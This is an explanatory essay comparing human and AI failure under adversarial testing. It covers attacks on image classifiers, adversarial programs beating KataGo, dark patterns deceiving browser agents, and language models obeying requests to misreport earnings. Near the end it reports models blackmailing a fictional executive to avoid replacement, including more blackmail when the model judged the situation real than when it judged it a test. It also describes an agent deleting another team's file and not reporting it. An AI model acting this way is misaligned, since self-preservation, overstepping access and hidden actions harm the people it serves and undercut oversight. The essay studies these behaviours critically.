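The scores near 50% have no human counterpart. If someone could search for images on which two particular people disagree, a third person's agreement with them would average only 50%. Reznik and colleagues can't say whether individuals have such weaknesses, because it is difficult to target one observer in an experiment.

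A search can also make the network look better than people. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures while using gradients to keep the network's answer correct. Five people got 85% of the unaltered pictures right but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones. The network got 100%, by design. A second network, not used in the search, got 48.5% of the most altered pictures right.

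The human figure of 8% rests on 12 judgements. People could also answer "cannot tell", which they did 83% of the time, while the networks always had to pick a label. Even so, the pilot is a useful counterpart to the panda image that a network labelled a gibbon. As with the cropped photographs, which side looked worse depended largely on how the images were searched for.

### Errors on images that nobody searched for

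Researchers can avoid this problem by using ordinary distortions, such as noise or low contrast, and asking whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. They often measure this with error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Here o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of pictures by chance. If they match on 84%, κ is 0.5.

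In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 65 distortion settings lowered human accuracy, then compared human and model errors within groups of settings that were about equally hard for people. The grouping matters because people make few errors on easy pictures and are close to guessing on the hardest ones, so pictures at either extreme reveal little about shared mistakes. Models often beat people on undistorted pictures, but people's errors overlapped more with each other's than with any model's. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently humanlike.

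Kang and colleagues found a similar gap with questions about pictures. Error consistency was about 0.4 between the best-matching models and people, compared with 0.63 between one person and the rest.

In the experiments that supplied Xu and colleagues' human data, participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise to limit further processing, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). In *LAION-C* (2025), another test with distorted images, 19 people had 2.5 seconds per picture and received bonuses for good performance. The shorter time suits a study of rapid recognition, but not an estimate of how people would perform in a job that lets them look again.

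## Go programs: searching for the weakness of a fixed opponent

An attacker can use gradients to quickly find an image that fools a network, but can also find a weakness by playing the same opponent over and over. Researchers did this to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, by training a second program against it. The second program beat KataGo in almost every game, even though human beginners can beat the second program.

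In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move.

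### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo's strongest network of 2022. They froze a copy so that it couldn't learn from its losses. They could run the network on any position, but not read its parameters. To train the attacking program, or adversary, they:

1. started with a random network that knew nothing about Go;
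2. had it play against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves;
3. let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies; and
4. began with early, weak versions of KataGo, moving to stronger versions or more search as the adversary improved.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary's stray stones were still in KataGo's territory, which kept that territory from counting under the computer rules. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones, and KataGo would win. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a new adversary.

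The new program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takmore than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the new program took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

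To win, the adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for a few months might find.

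KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that Go programs like it misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, which are rare in normal play. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing a stone or two to break the ring without changing who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently.

The adversary is weak against ordinary players. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. This shows that it exploits a specific flaw in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

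A Go expert on the team then learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on KGS, which ran a version of KataGo. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. A human professional's good record in ordinary games can't rule out a hidden weakness either, and the same is true of a driver's good record on ordinary roads.

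### Defences that new adversaries beat

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a retrained network that used just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tested two other defences. One was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all of these programs in many games:

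| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
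| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row gives 10%, whereas Wang and colleagues gave 14%, because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo had received more training. The transformer's figure is so large because that program had little training, although it still reached the level of top human players.

Most of the new adversaries used variations on the ring. One instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. That adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

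These win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each program faced a different adversary. The May 2024 network had trained longer against rings than the December 2023 one but lost more often, perhaps because it faced a better adversary. Similarly, the programs from rounds five, six and eight of the nine rounds resisted their own adversaries fairly well, but the final adversary beat them all. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those programs had only seemed more robust because the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

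Testing a new program against an old adversary can also make the program look safer than it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining transformer and convolutional layers cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%, but that adversary had trained against a different network. The same adversary won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, while an adversary they trained against the transformer won 78%. The combined design may help, but measuring how much would require training a new adversary against it.

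The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't show how a 2026 version would do.

### A program that stays the same and a player who adapts

KataGo's network changes only when its developers release a new one. Until then, an attacker can repeat a trick that works and adjust one that fails. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 games just to measure one win rate. Playing that many against a human professional would take almost three years at one serious game a day, and the professional, who remembers earlier games, would probably learn to watch for rings long before the end.

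A match in July 2026 shows how a strong player responds to a loss. South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, faced KataGo with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. After losing the first game heavily, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin won that game by 4.5 points, then took the deciding game by 11.5 points after avoiding fights and playing for territory.

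Three games are too few to prove that the change of plan caused the wins. If every game had been a coin toss, a loss followed by two wins would happen one time in eight. But an attacker who had found a way to beat Shin in the first game couldn't have relied on it two days later.

For anyone deciding whether to use a program, its inability to adapt is a real weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program during an attack. But when comparing gaps in people's understanding of Go with gaps in KataGo's, letting only the attacker adapt gives the attacker an advantage that has little to do with understanding.

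### This trap and other possible traps

The claim that people wouldn't fall for KataGo's trap has good support. The adversary's low rank on KGS suggests that most experienced players beat it. Based on an analysis of the positions, Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time", usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. To test the claim directly, researchers could show amateurs the board just before KataGo's losing move, without any warning, and count how many save the ring. If many failed, the claim would be wrong.

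The claim that people have no comparable weakness is untested, because nobody has trained an adversary to find a strategy that beats professionals but loses to much weaker players. The existing adversary is a poor substitute because it trained only against KataGo. It won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, yet people have beaten both by building rings by hand. An opponent can therefore do well against an adversary trained to beat a different opponent and still have a serious weakness.

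On KGS, the adversary also used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won many more games with an accurate model of people. They may be right about this adversary, but we can infer little from that about one trained against people from the start.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard they call "human-robust", which roughly means that a program's worst performance should be better than the average human's. The test involves a hypothetical observer who knows where the program will go wrong and asks a person of ordinary skill to take over at those points. The program fails if that person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result.

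This standard is useful for finding out whether a program makes mistakes that people would avoid, but it is applied only to the program's worst moments. If KataGo could take over at a professional's worst moments, it would win many games the professional lost. The professional would fail the standard too, so failing it doesn't show that a program is less robust than a person.

### An adversary trained on human choices

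Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for human weaknesses in tasks much simpler than Go. Training an adversary directly on people would have taken too many trials, so they trained a network to predict people's choices in the ordinary version of a task, froze it, and trained an adversary against it. They then tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

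In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could choose when. To make people prefer one square, it gave that square its rewards when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were likely to miss them. The researchers built the model from 484 people's choices and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

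In another task, with 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared, and it placed more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. Both averages exclude people who made 32 or more errors.

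The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its goal was to maximise its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the final round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. A version trained to equalise earnings, tested on 155 people, narrowed the gap between its earnings and theirs.

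These results show that a search can find ways to steer people, but most of the effects are unlike losing a game of Go from a winning position. Given the available evidence, it is sensible to keep choosing the square that has been giving rewards, or to trust a partner who has repaid generously. Only the task with the rare shapes has clearly wrong answers, and in that task the adversary caused about two extra errors in 350 trials.

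The participants also differed greatly from Go professionals, since they had no special training and earned 40 cents, plus small bonuses in two of the tasks. Experts with more at stake might be harder to steer. But the adversary had trained on an imperfect model of people. It got the model to choose the target square 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people, so an adversary trained directly on people might do better.

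The square task also shows how much an adversary depends on the opponent it trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it steered that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time. The adversary trained against the model of people did so only 55.2% of the time. The algorithm's adversary steered the model of people to the target 58.1% of the time.

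A fairer test with Go could, like these experiments, limit each person to a single session with the adversary, so that nobody could prepare for a rematch. Researchers could train a model on professionals' game records, search for a strategy that beats the model but loses to weak players, and then try it once on each of many professionals. If repeated searches found nothing, while equally thorough searches kept finding weaknesses in Go programs, that would be good evidence that people have no comparable weakness.

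## Deceptive web pages: people and AI agents facing the same manipulation

A dark pattern is a design that steers users of a website or app into choices against their interest. One common example is a pre-ticked box that adds a paid protection plan to an order. Another is a pop-up that makes users choose between "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification". AI agents that operate a browser on someone's behalf now encounter the same designs.

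The adversarial images and Go strategies came from searches for weaknesses in machines, whereas dark patterns were first designed to influence people. Researchers can give a person and an agent the same task on the same page without warning either of them, which comes close to matched adversarial probing. Three research teams have tried this, with different results.

### SusBench: little difference between people and agents

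*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 people with five agents on 313 tasks across 55 live websites, including Amazon and Uber Eats. A browser extension added a dark pattern to a page as it loaded. The researchers took nine types of pattern from published lists, leaving out those with no definite on-screen form and those that require no action from the user. A language model drafted the code for 123 designs, and at least one researcher revised each until it looked real. Participants thought they were in a simulated shopping study, and 25 of the 29 believed the patterns were part of the websites.

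In most cases, a person or agent avoided a pattern by declining whatever it promoted. To avoid the hidden-information pattern, they had to click the text that concealed the information. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. These figures exclude trials in which the person or agent never responded to the pattern.

The overall differences among the five agents and the people were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If all six had the same true rate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that the rates are equal.

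The published figures imply about 302 scored human trials, or roughly one per task. If each agent had a similar number and the trials were independent, a comparison between people and one agent would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 percentage points. But each person completed about ten trials, so if some people were consistently more careful than others, the difference would have to be larger, perhaps 13 points, to have the same chance of being detected.

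Under the same assumption, the best agent's true rate could be between 7 points below the human rate and 8 points above it, and the weakest agent's could be between 13 points below and 3 points above. A very large gap is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. To show equality, researchers would have to decide how small a difference is negligible and show that the whole range lies within that limit, as equivalence testing is designed to do.

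The results for individual types of pattern are much less precise because each had only about 20 to 45 human trials. People avoided preselected options 44% of the time, compared with 13% for an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even this gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 135 comparisons. All five agents did worse than people on preselected options and hidden information, but three did better on pop-up advertisements.

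Guo and colleagues suggest that agents could stand in for people in early tests of a design, but they advise checking the results against human data. This is important because two groups that are fooled equally often on average can fall for different tricks.

### DECEPTICON: agents fall for about twice as many

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found a much larger gap. They tested six agents and 200 people, recruited through Prolific, on six categories of deceptive patterns. Of the 700 tasks, 600 used websites generated by language models and 100 used archived copies of real pages. A pattern counted as successful if it produced the unwanted outcome, whether or not the person or agent also completed the task.

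The patterns worked much more often on every agent than on people. They worked on people in 31.0% of cases on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones. For agents, the rates ranged from 59.6% to 78.5% on the generated sites and from 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones. The paper's summary gives a figure of over 70% for agents, but only four of the six agents exceeded that on the generated sites, and only one did on the real sites.

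The researchers also made copies of the generated sites without the dark patterns. On these copies, the unwanted outcomes never occurred, and people and agents completed nearly every task. The agents' trouble therefore came from the patterns, not from an inability to use the sites.

Warnings helped the agents only partly. In one test, Cuvin and colleagues told four agents which kind of trick the site contained and how to avoid it. The tricks still worked 39% to 50% of the time, more often than on people who had no warning.

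### Why the two studies disagree

The human results are almost the same in both studies. Deceptive patterns worked on people in 32.5% of cases in SusBench and in 31.0% and 33.4% in DECEPTICON. SusBench's participants were mostly young, well-educated people who came to a university campus, whereas DECEPTICON's worked online. The tasks differed too, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. But the disagreement between the studies comes almost entirely from the agent results, so differences between the participants can't easily explain it.

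Both studies used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap either. Deceptive patterns worked on GPT-5 in 32% of cases in SusBench and 71% in DECEPTICON. The studies used different software to connect the models to the browser, which may account for some of the difference.

Cuvin and colleagues also tried the two purpose-built agents from SusBench, made by OpenAI and Anthropic, on 60 tasks. The patterns worked in 42% and 47% of cases, not far above the 36% and 38% in SusBench. However, the agents failed 38% and 28% of the tasks, and an agent that gets lost may never reach the trap. If those failures were excluded, much as SusBench excluded trials with no response, the rates would rise to about 68% and 64%. (This assumes that none of the failed attempts also triggered a pattern.)

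Two other explanations are weak. The gap was also large on the archived real pages, so it probably didn't arise just because the generated websites were unusually hard for agents. SusBench was small, but a gap of 30 or 40 points would almost certainly have shown up in it.

Selection of tasks that agents fail is harder to rule out. For the generated tasks, a language model wrote code for each dark pattern, with instructions to push the user towards a failure, and an agent then attempted the task. The method can use that attempt to make the next version harder, but the researchers ran only one round to avoid fitting the patterns to the agent. They cut 1,990 candidates to 600 by removing broken patterns, tasks that nobody could solve, and duplicates. They don't list an agent's success as a reason for removal, so the filtering was not adversarial.

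The real pages went through a different filter, in which a language model flagged pages that seemed to contain dark patterns and people then checked them. This could have favoured the agents, because it selected patterns that a model could recognise.

A comparison by type of pattern is more informative. The table gives the share of cases in which the patterns worked, using DECEPTICON's generated sites:

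| Type of pattern | SusBench: people | SusBench: agents | DECEPTICON: people | DECEPTICON: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected or added extras | 56% | 63–87% | 55% | 50–86% |
| Claims about other customers | 9% | 6–7% | 18% | 60–94% |
| Forced action | 8% | 8–17% | 34% | 46–72% |

The categories don't match exactly. The first row compares SusBench's preselected options with a DECEPTICON category that also includes hidden fees. Even so, the two studies' results for people nearly match in this row, as do their results for agents. Their results differ sharply for social proof, which means claims that other customers have bought or liked something.

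The likely reason is that these claims influenced different decisions. In SusBench, a typical claim encouraged the user to add something extra and appeared next to a button marked "No, thanks". An agent that does only what its user asked will refuse. In DECEPTICON, the claim could influence which product the agent bought. A request for "the best" product doesn't specify criteria, so an agent may treat popularity as evidence of quality.

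An example in DECEPTICON shows why such choices are hard to score. Two air fryers cost $882.90 each, but one appeared to be reduced from $1,669.99. The agent chose that one, reasoning that it was better value or had originally been better. The discount influenced the agent, but the user might have lost nothing, whereas choosing an unwanted protection plan clearly costs the user money.

This doesn't excuse the agents entirely, because people given the same instructions on the same pages resisted far more often. It suggests that agents are about as good as people at refusing extras that nobody requested, but worse at ignoring sales talk when they have to choose. Researchers could test this by rewriting DECEPTICON's requests to ask for, say, the cheapest product that meets a stated requirement. If popularity claims still worked on agents 60% to 94% of the time, the explanation would be wrong.

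### Agents that stop and ask

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six AI agents and 22 people on 16 dark patterns. They took the patterns from a published classification, leaving out nine that overlapped with others, didn't suit a short experiment or were hard to measure. Each pattern had its own purpose-built website, modelled on services such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. The researchers wrote a separate rule for each pattern to decide whether a person or agent had avoided it, for example by changing a bad default setting.

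Each person did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the task and could approve or reject its actions. This left only about 11 people for each pattern in each condition, so one person's choice could change a result by nine percentage points.

People working alone avoided 72% of the patterns on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which all ran through the same browser software, each avoided 10 of the 16, or 63%. Operator avoided 11 and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Its score is 69%, close to the human average, if stopping counts as a failure, and 100% if it counts as avoidance.

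The outcome depends on what the user does next, so neither rule is quite right. On the five patterns where Operator had stopped, people avoided the trick 33% of the time when working alone and 54% of the time when supervising. A request for confirmation gives the user a chance to notice the trick, but many will miss it.

People supervising Operator avoided the dark pattern in 85% of cases across all 16 patterns. Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Some of the improvement came from Operator, which had avoided most of the patterns itself. Supervisors often looked only at what the agent had chosen, and they reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

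In SusBench, OpenAI's agent often asked for confirmation, so the researchers had another model reply, with instructions to say "yes" to requests for permission. This let the agent finish its tasks, but an attentive user might have refused some of those requests. The agent's score of 63.7% may therefore understate how well it would protect such a user.

An agent can also avoid a pattern without recognising it. Tang and colleagues found that agents often picked the first or cheapest option without mentioning the manipulation in their reasoning. They doubt that this success will carry over to new designs. People's success may not carry over either, since several SusBench participants described dismissing pop-ups by reflex, without reading them.

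### Newer agents, but no new human baseline

Those three studies used models that are now at least a year old. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026) tested newer agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in nine simulated online marketplaces where each request had exactly one best product. The researchers compared a neutral version of each marketplace with one that used eight common ways of steering shoppers, such as sponsored listings and prices that rise later in the purchase. All the information was true, so the agents only had to find it and compare the products correctly.

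Across five models, the steering cut the rate of buying the best product from 78.6% to 17.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but its rate still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. This measure is stricter than one that checks only for an unwanted extra, because buying any product except the best one counts as a failure.

In the hardest tasks, with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of attempts on the neutral site and in none of 50 attempts on the steered site, where it stopped on the first page every time. Many people might also stop there, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show whether agents are easier to steer than people.

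The results fit the explanation for the gap between SusBench and DECEPTICON. When Li and colleagues used only claims of scarcity or popularity, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 59 of 60 attempts. With only sponsored listings, it did so in 38 of 60. Clear criteria may have protected it from popularity claims, though it is also newer than the models in DECEPTICON.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether more capable models are easier to manipulate. In DECEPTICON, deceptive patterns worked on the smallest of four related Qwen models in 44% of cases and on the largest in 74%. But the smallest completed only 12% of its tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from getting lost. CAVEAT counts getting lost as a failure, and more capable models did better in that study. On one marketplace with steering turned on, giving GPT-5.6 Sol more time to reason raised its score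 from 51.7% to 90.0%.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested five agents on seven kinds of deception after warning them that websites might be untrustworthy. GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well, but it consistently failed to notice when links led to the wrong page or checkout totals were too high, even when given detailed rules that included checking the total.

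Extra software can greatly reduce how often deceptions succeed against an agent. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) reports that a defence called Veer left only one deceptive outcome in 315 trials on the same set of deceptions. An agent's result therefore applies to its particular model and software, not to AI agents in general. To compare that result with people's, researchers would also need to decide which tools the people may use.

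### What is still unmatched

People and agents don't see the same thing, even on the same page. Three agents in SusBench received screenshots with a box drawn around each button. The boxes could reveal a faint close button that people missed, and all three agents did better than people on pop-up advertisements. But the box around a disguised advertisement sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. Two of the three agents avoided only about 46% of disguised advertisements, compared with 60% for people and 84% for the two agents that saw plain screenshots.

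In DECEPTICON, each agent tried every task ten times, while people supplied about one answer per task on the generated sites and ten on the real ones. People who meet one trick after another may become suspicious. Four of the 29 people in SusBench suspected that the researchers had added some of the patterns. None of the shoppers in these studies was spending their own money, so they may have been less careful than usual.

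Companies can try designs on their customers and keep the ones that increase sales, so the dark patterns in use today may have survived because they work on people. This is like keeping a test question because a model got it wrong, except that the selection is against people. If the patterns were selected this way, agents may look better in these studies than they would against patterns developed to fool agents.

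But people have had years to learn the common tricks. One SusBench participant described an "automatic instinct" to close anything that pops up. Making the unwanted option look like the main button is a widespread trick, and people avoided it every time. Guo and colleagues suggest familiarity may explain this.

In a closer comparison, designers would get the same number of attempts to develop new deceptive patterns against people as against agents. Researchers could then test both sets of patterns on new participants and on agents that the designers hadn't used. The human tests would be harder to run, since it can be unethical to test designs that exploit people's psychological or emotional vulnerabilities.

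## Instructions to cheat: people and models given the same orders

In the studies of deceptive web pages, the user wanted an honest result, but users sometimes want a dishonest one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and language models the same written instructions for reporting someone else's earnings. Some of the instructions asked them to lie, and the models obeyed those far more often than the people did.

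### Two tasks with a reason to lie

The first task is standard in research on dishonesty. A person sees ten die rolls and reports them, earning one US cent per point reported. In this version everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

Köbis and colleagues recruited 390 people as "principals", who each wrote two instructions for reporting die rolls on their behalf, one for a human agent and one for a machine. The principals then stated what they expected the agent to report for each roll, and the researchers used those expectations to classify the request. The true rolls counted as honesty, ten sixes as full cheating, and smaller exaggerations as partial cheating.

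Another 975 people acted as agents. Each carried out four instructions without knowing whether the principal had written them for a person or a machine. GPT-4 received the same instructions, along with a description of the task and the principal's pay.

In the second task, people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income. The researchers took a 35% "tax" on the declared amount and gave it to the Red Cross, so anyone who declared too little kept money meant for charity. Declaring nothing counted as full cheating. The task involved 695 principals and 869 human agents.

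### How often each side obeyed

People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the institute that led the research. They differed when the principal wanted full cheating:

| Agent | Complied in the die-roll task | Complied in the tax task |
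|---|---|---|
| People | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 61% |

The researchers later gave four models the full-cheating requests written for machines. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The models generally complied less often in the tax task, but compliance was still the most common response from every model.

Köbis and colleagues also tested three reminders. The first was that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, the second was that misreporting a roll is a form of dishonesty, and the third was an outright ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each reminder either in the system prompt, where a company sets general rules for a model, or at the end of the principal's message.

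In the die-roll task, refusal was GPT-4's most common response under all six combinations. The other three models usually kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the principal's message. Across the models, a ban in that position cut the odds of compliance by a factor of about 125, enough to lower a compliance rate of 98% to roughly 28%. In the tax task, the two milder reminders also produced mostly honest reports when they came at the end of the message, except with Llama 3.3.

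A ban on cheating is the most effective safeguard but also the least practical, since a principal who wants to cheat won't add one. The human agents had no reminder, so the fair comparison is with the models' rates without a reminder.

### How well the two sides match

The choice of instructions favours neither side, because ordinary people wrote them and nobody kept or dropped a request because a model had obeyed it. Principals might have phrased their requests differently for machines, so the researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, and found that the models still complied while many people still refused.

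People had a small financial reason to cheat and the models had none, which should have narrowed the gap between them. Human agents earned five cents for each roll they reported as the principal expected, on one of their four instructions chosen at random. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so someone who answered a full-cheating request honestly would earn 10 cents instead of 50 if that instruction was chosen.

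Other conditions may have made people more honest than usual. Participants knew they were in a study, and the rolls appeared on a screen instead of on a die that only they could see, which tends to increase honesty. Some may have worried that lying would harm their standing with Prolific, the platform that recruited them. The sums were also tiny, whereas a tax adviser with a wealthy client would have more to gain from cheating but could also lose their licence.

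As in the car wash survey, the human figure doesn't measure how consistent any one person was, since most would have seen at most one full-cheating request. But if one person refuses, the principal can ask another. If people decide independently and each has a 42% chance of complying, the chance that at least one of five will comply is 93%, the same as GPT-4's rate on a single request. In practice, asking around takes time and risks exposure, and a model removes that obstacle even when plenty of people are willing.

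The 98% figure also comes from a looser scoring rule. In that test, the researchers ran each model four times per instruction and classified the median of the four totals. Three reports of ten sixes and one honest report have a median of 60, so a model that refused to cheat in one of its four runs still counted as fully compliant. If each run independently had a 93% chance of full cheating and was otherwise honest, this rule would give about 97%. GPT-4's apparent rise from 93% to 98% could therefore come mostly from the scoring, which makes 93% the better figure to compare with the human one.

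None of these differences comes close to explaining a gap of 51 percentage points. For these tasks and models, there is good evidence that the machines were more obedient. It is less clear that obedience was a failure in the die-roll task, where the money came only from a research budget. In the tax task, the money came out of a charitable donation, and compliance fell by more than a third for both people and models. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the charity may not be the reason for the drop.

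All four models came out before the end of 2024, so their rates may not apply to the models of 2026. Newer models wouldn't necessarily refuse more often, since GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and responded best to the reminders. The study's materials and data are public, so it would be easy to give the same requests to current models.

### Blackmail in a constructed dilemma

Some of the best-known evidence of AI misconduct comes from studies with no human comparison group. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers had models handle the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to have the model replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

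The researchers designed the scenario to encourage blackmail, though they never told the models to do it. They revised the prompt to make the important facts stand out and the harmful action more convenient, and they left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The scenario came from a search for failure, like the exam questions that were added to a benchmark because a model had failed them. The 96% rate describes behaviour in that scenario and doesn't measure the chance of blackmail in an ordinary office.

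In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) mention the blackmail result while criticising research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those researchers relied on anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously, but they want fewer anecdotes and better control conditions.

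The blackmail study is stronger evidence than an anecdote because it reports how often the behaviour occurred over repeated runs. It shows that several models would blackmail someone without being asked to, and it allows comparisons between models under the same prompt. But we can't use it to judge whether models are more prone to blackmail than people, because there appears to be no published study that has put people through the same scenario.

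Such a study would be hard to design. A person can't face replacement the way a model does, so the nearest equivalent might be an employee who is about to be fired and discovers the boss's secret. Making participants believe in the threat would raise ethical problems, and people who know they are role-playing may choose blackmail just to see what happens.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a human study would need to ask participants whether they thought the situation was real.

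### Cheating without being told to

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

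The test has 25 scenarios, and a model's score is its average rate of cheating across them. Scores for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are informative because every model faced the same scenarios under the same rules. The order of models with similar scores is less certain. For example, Faisal reports a score of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

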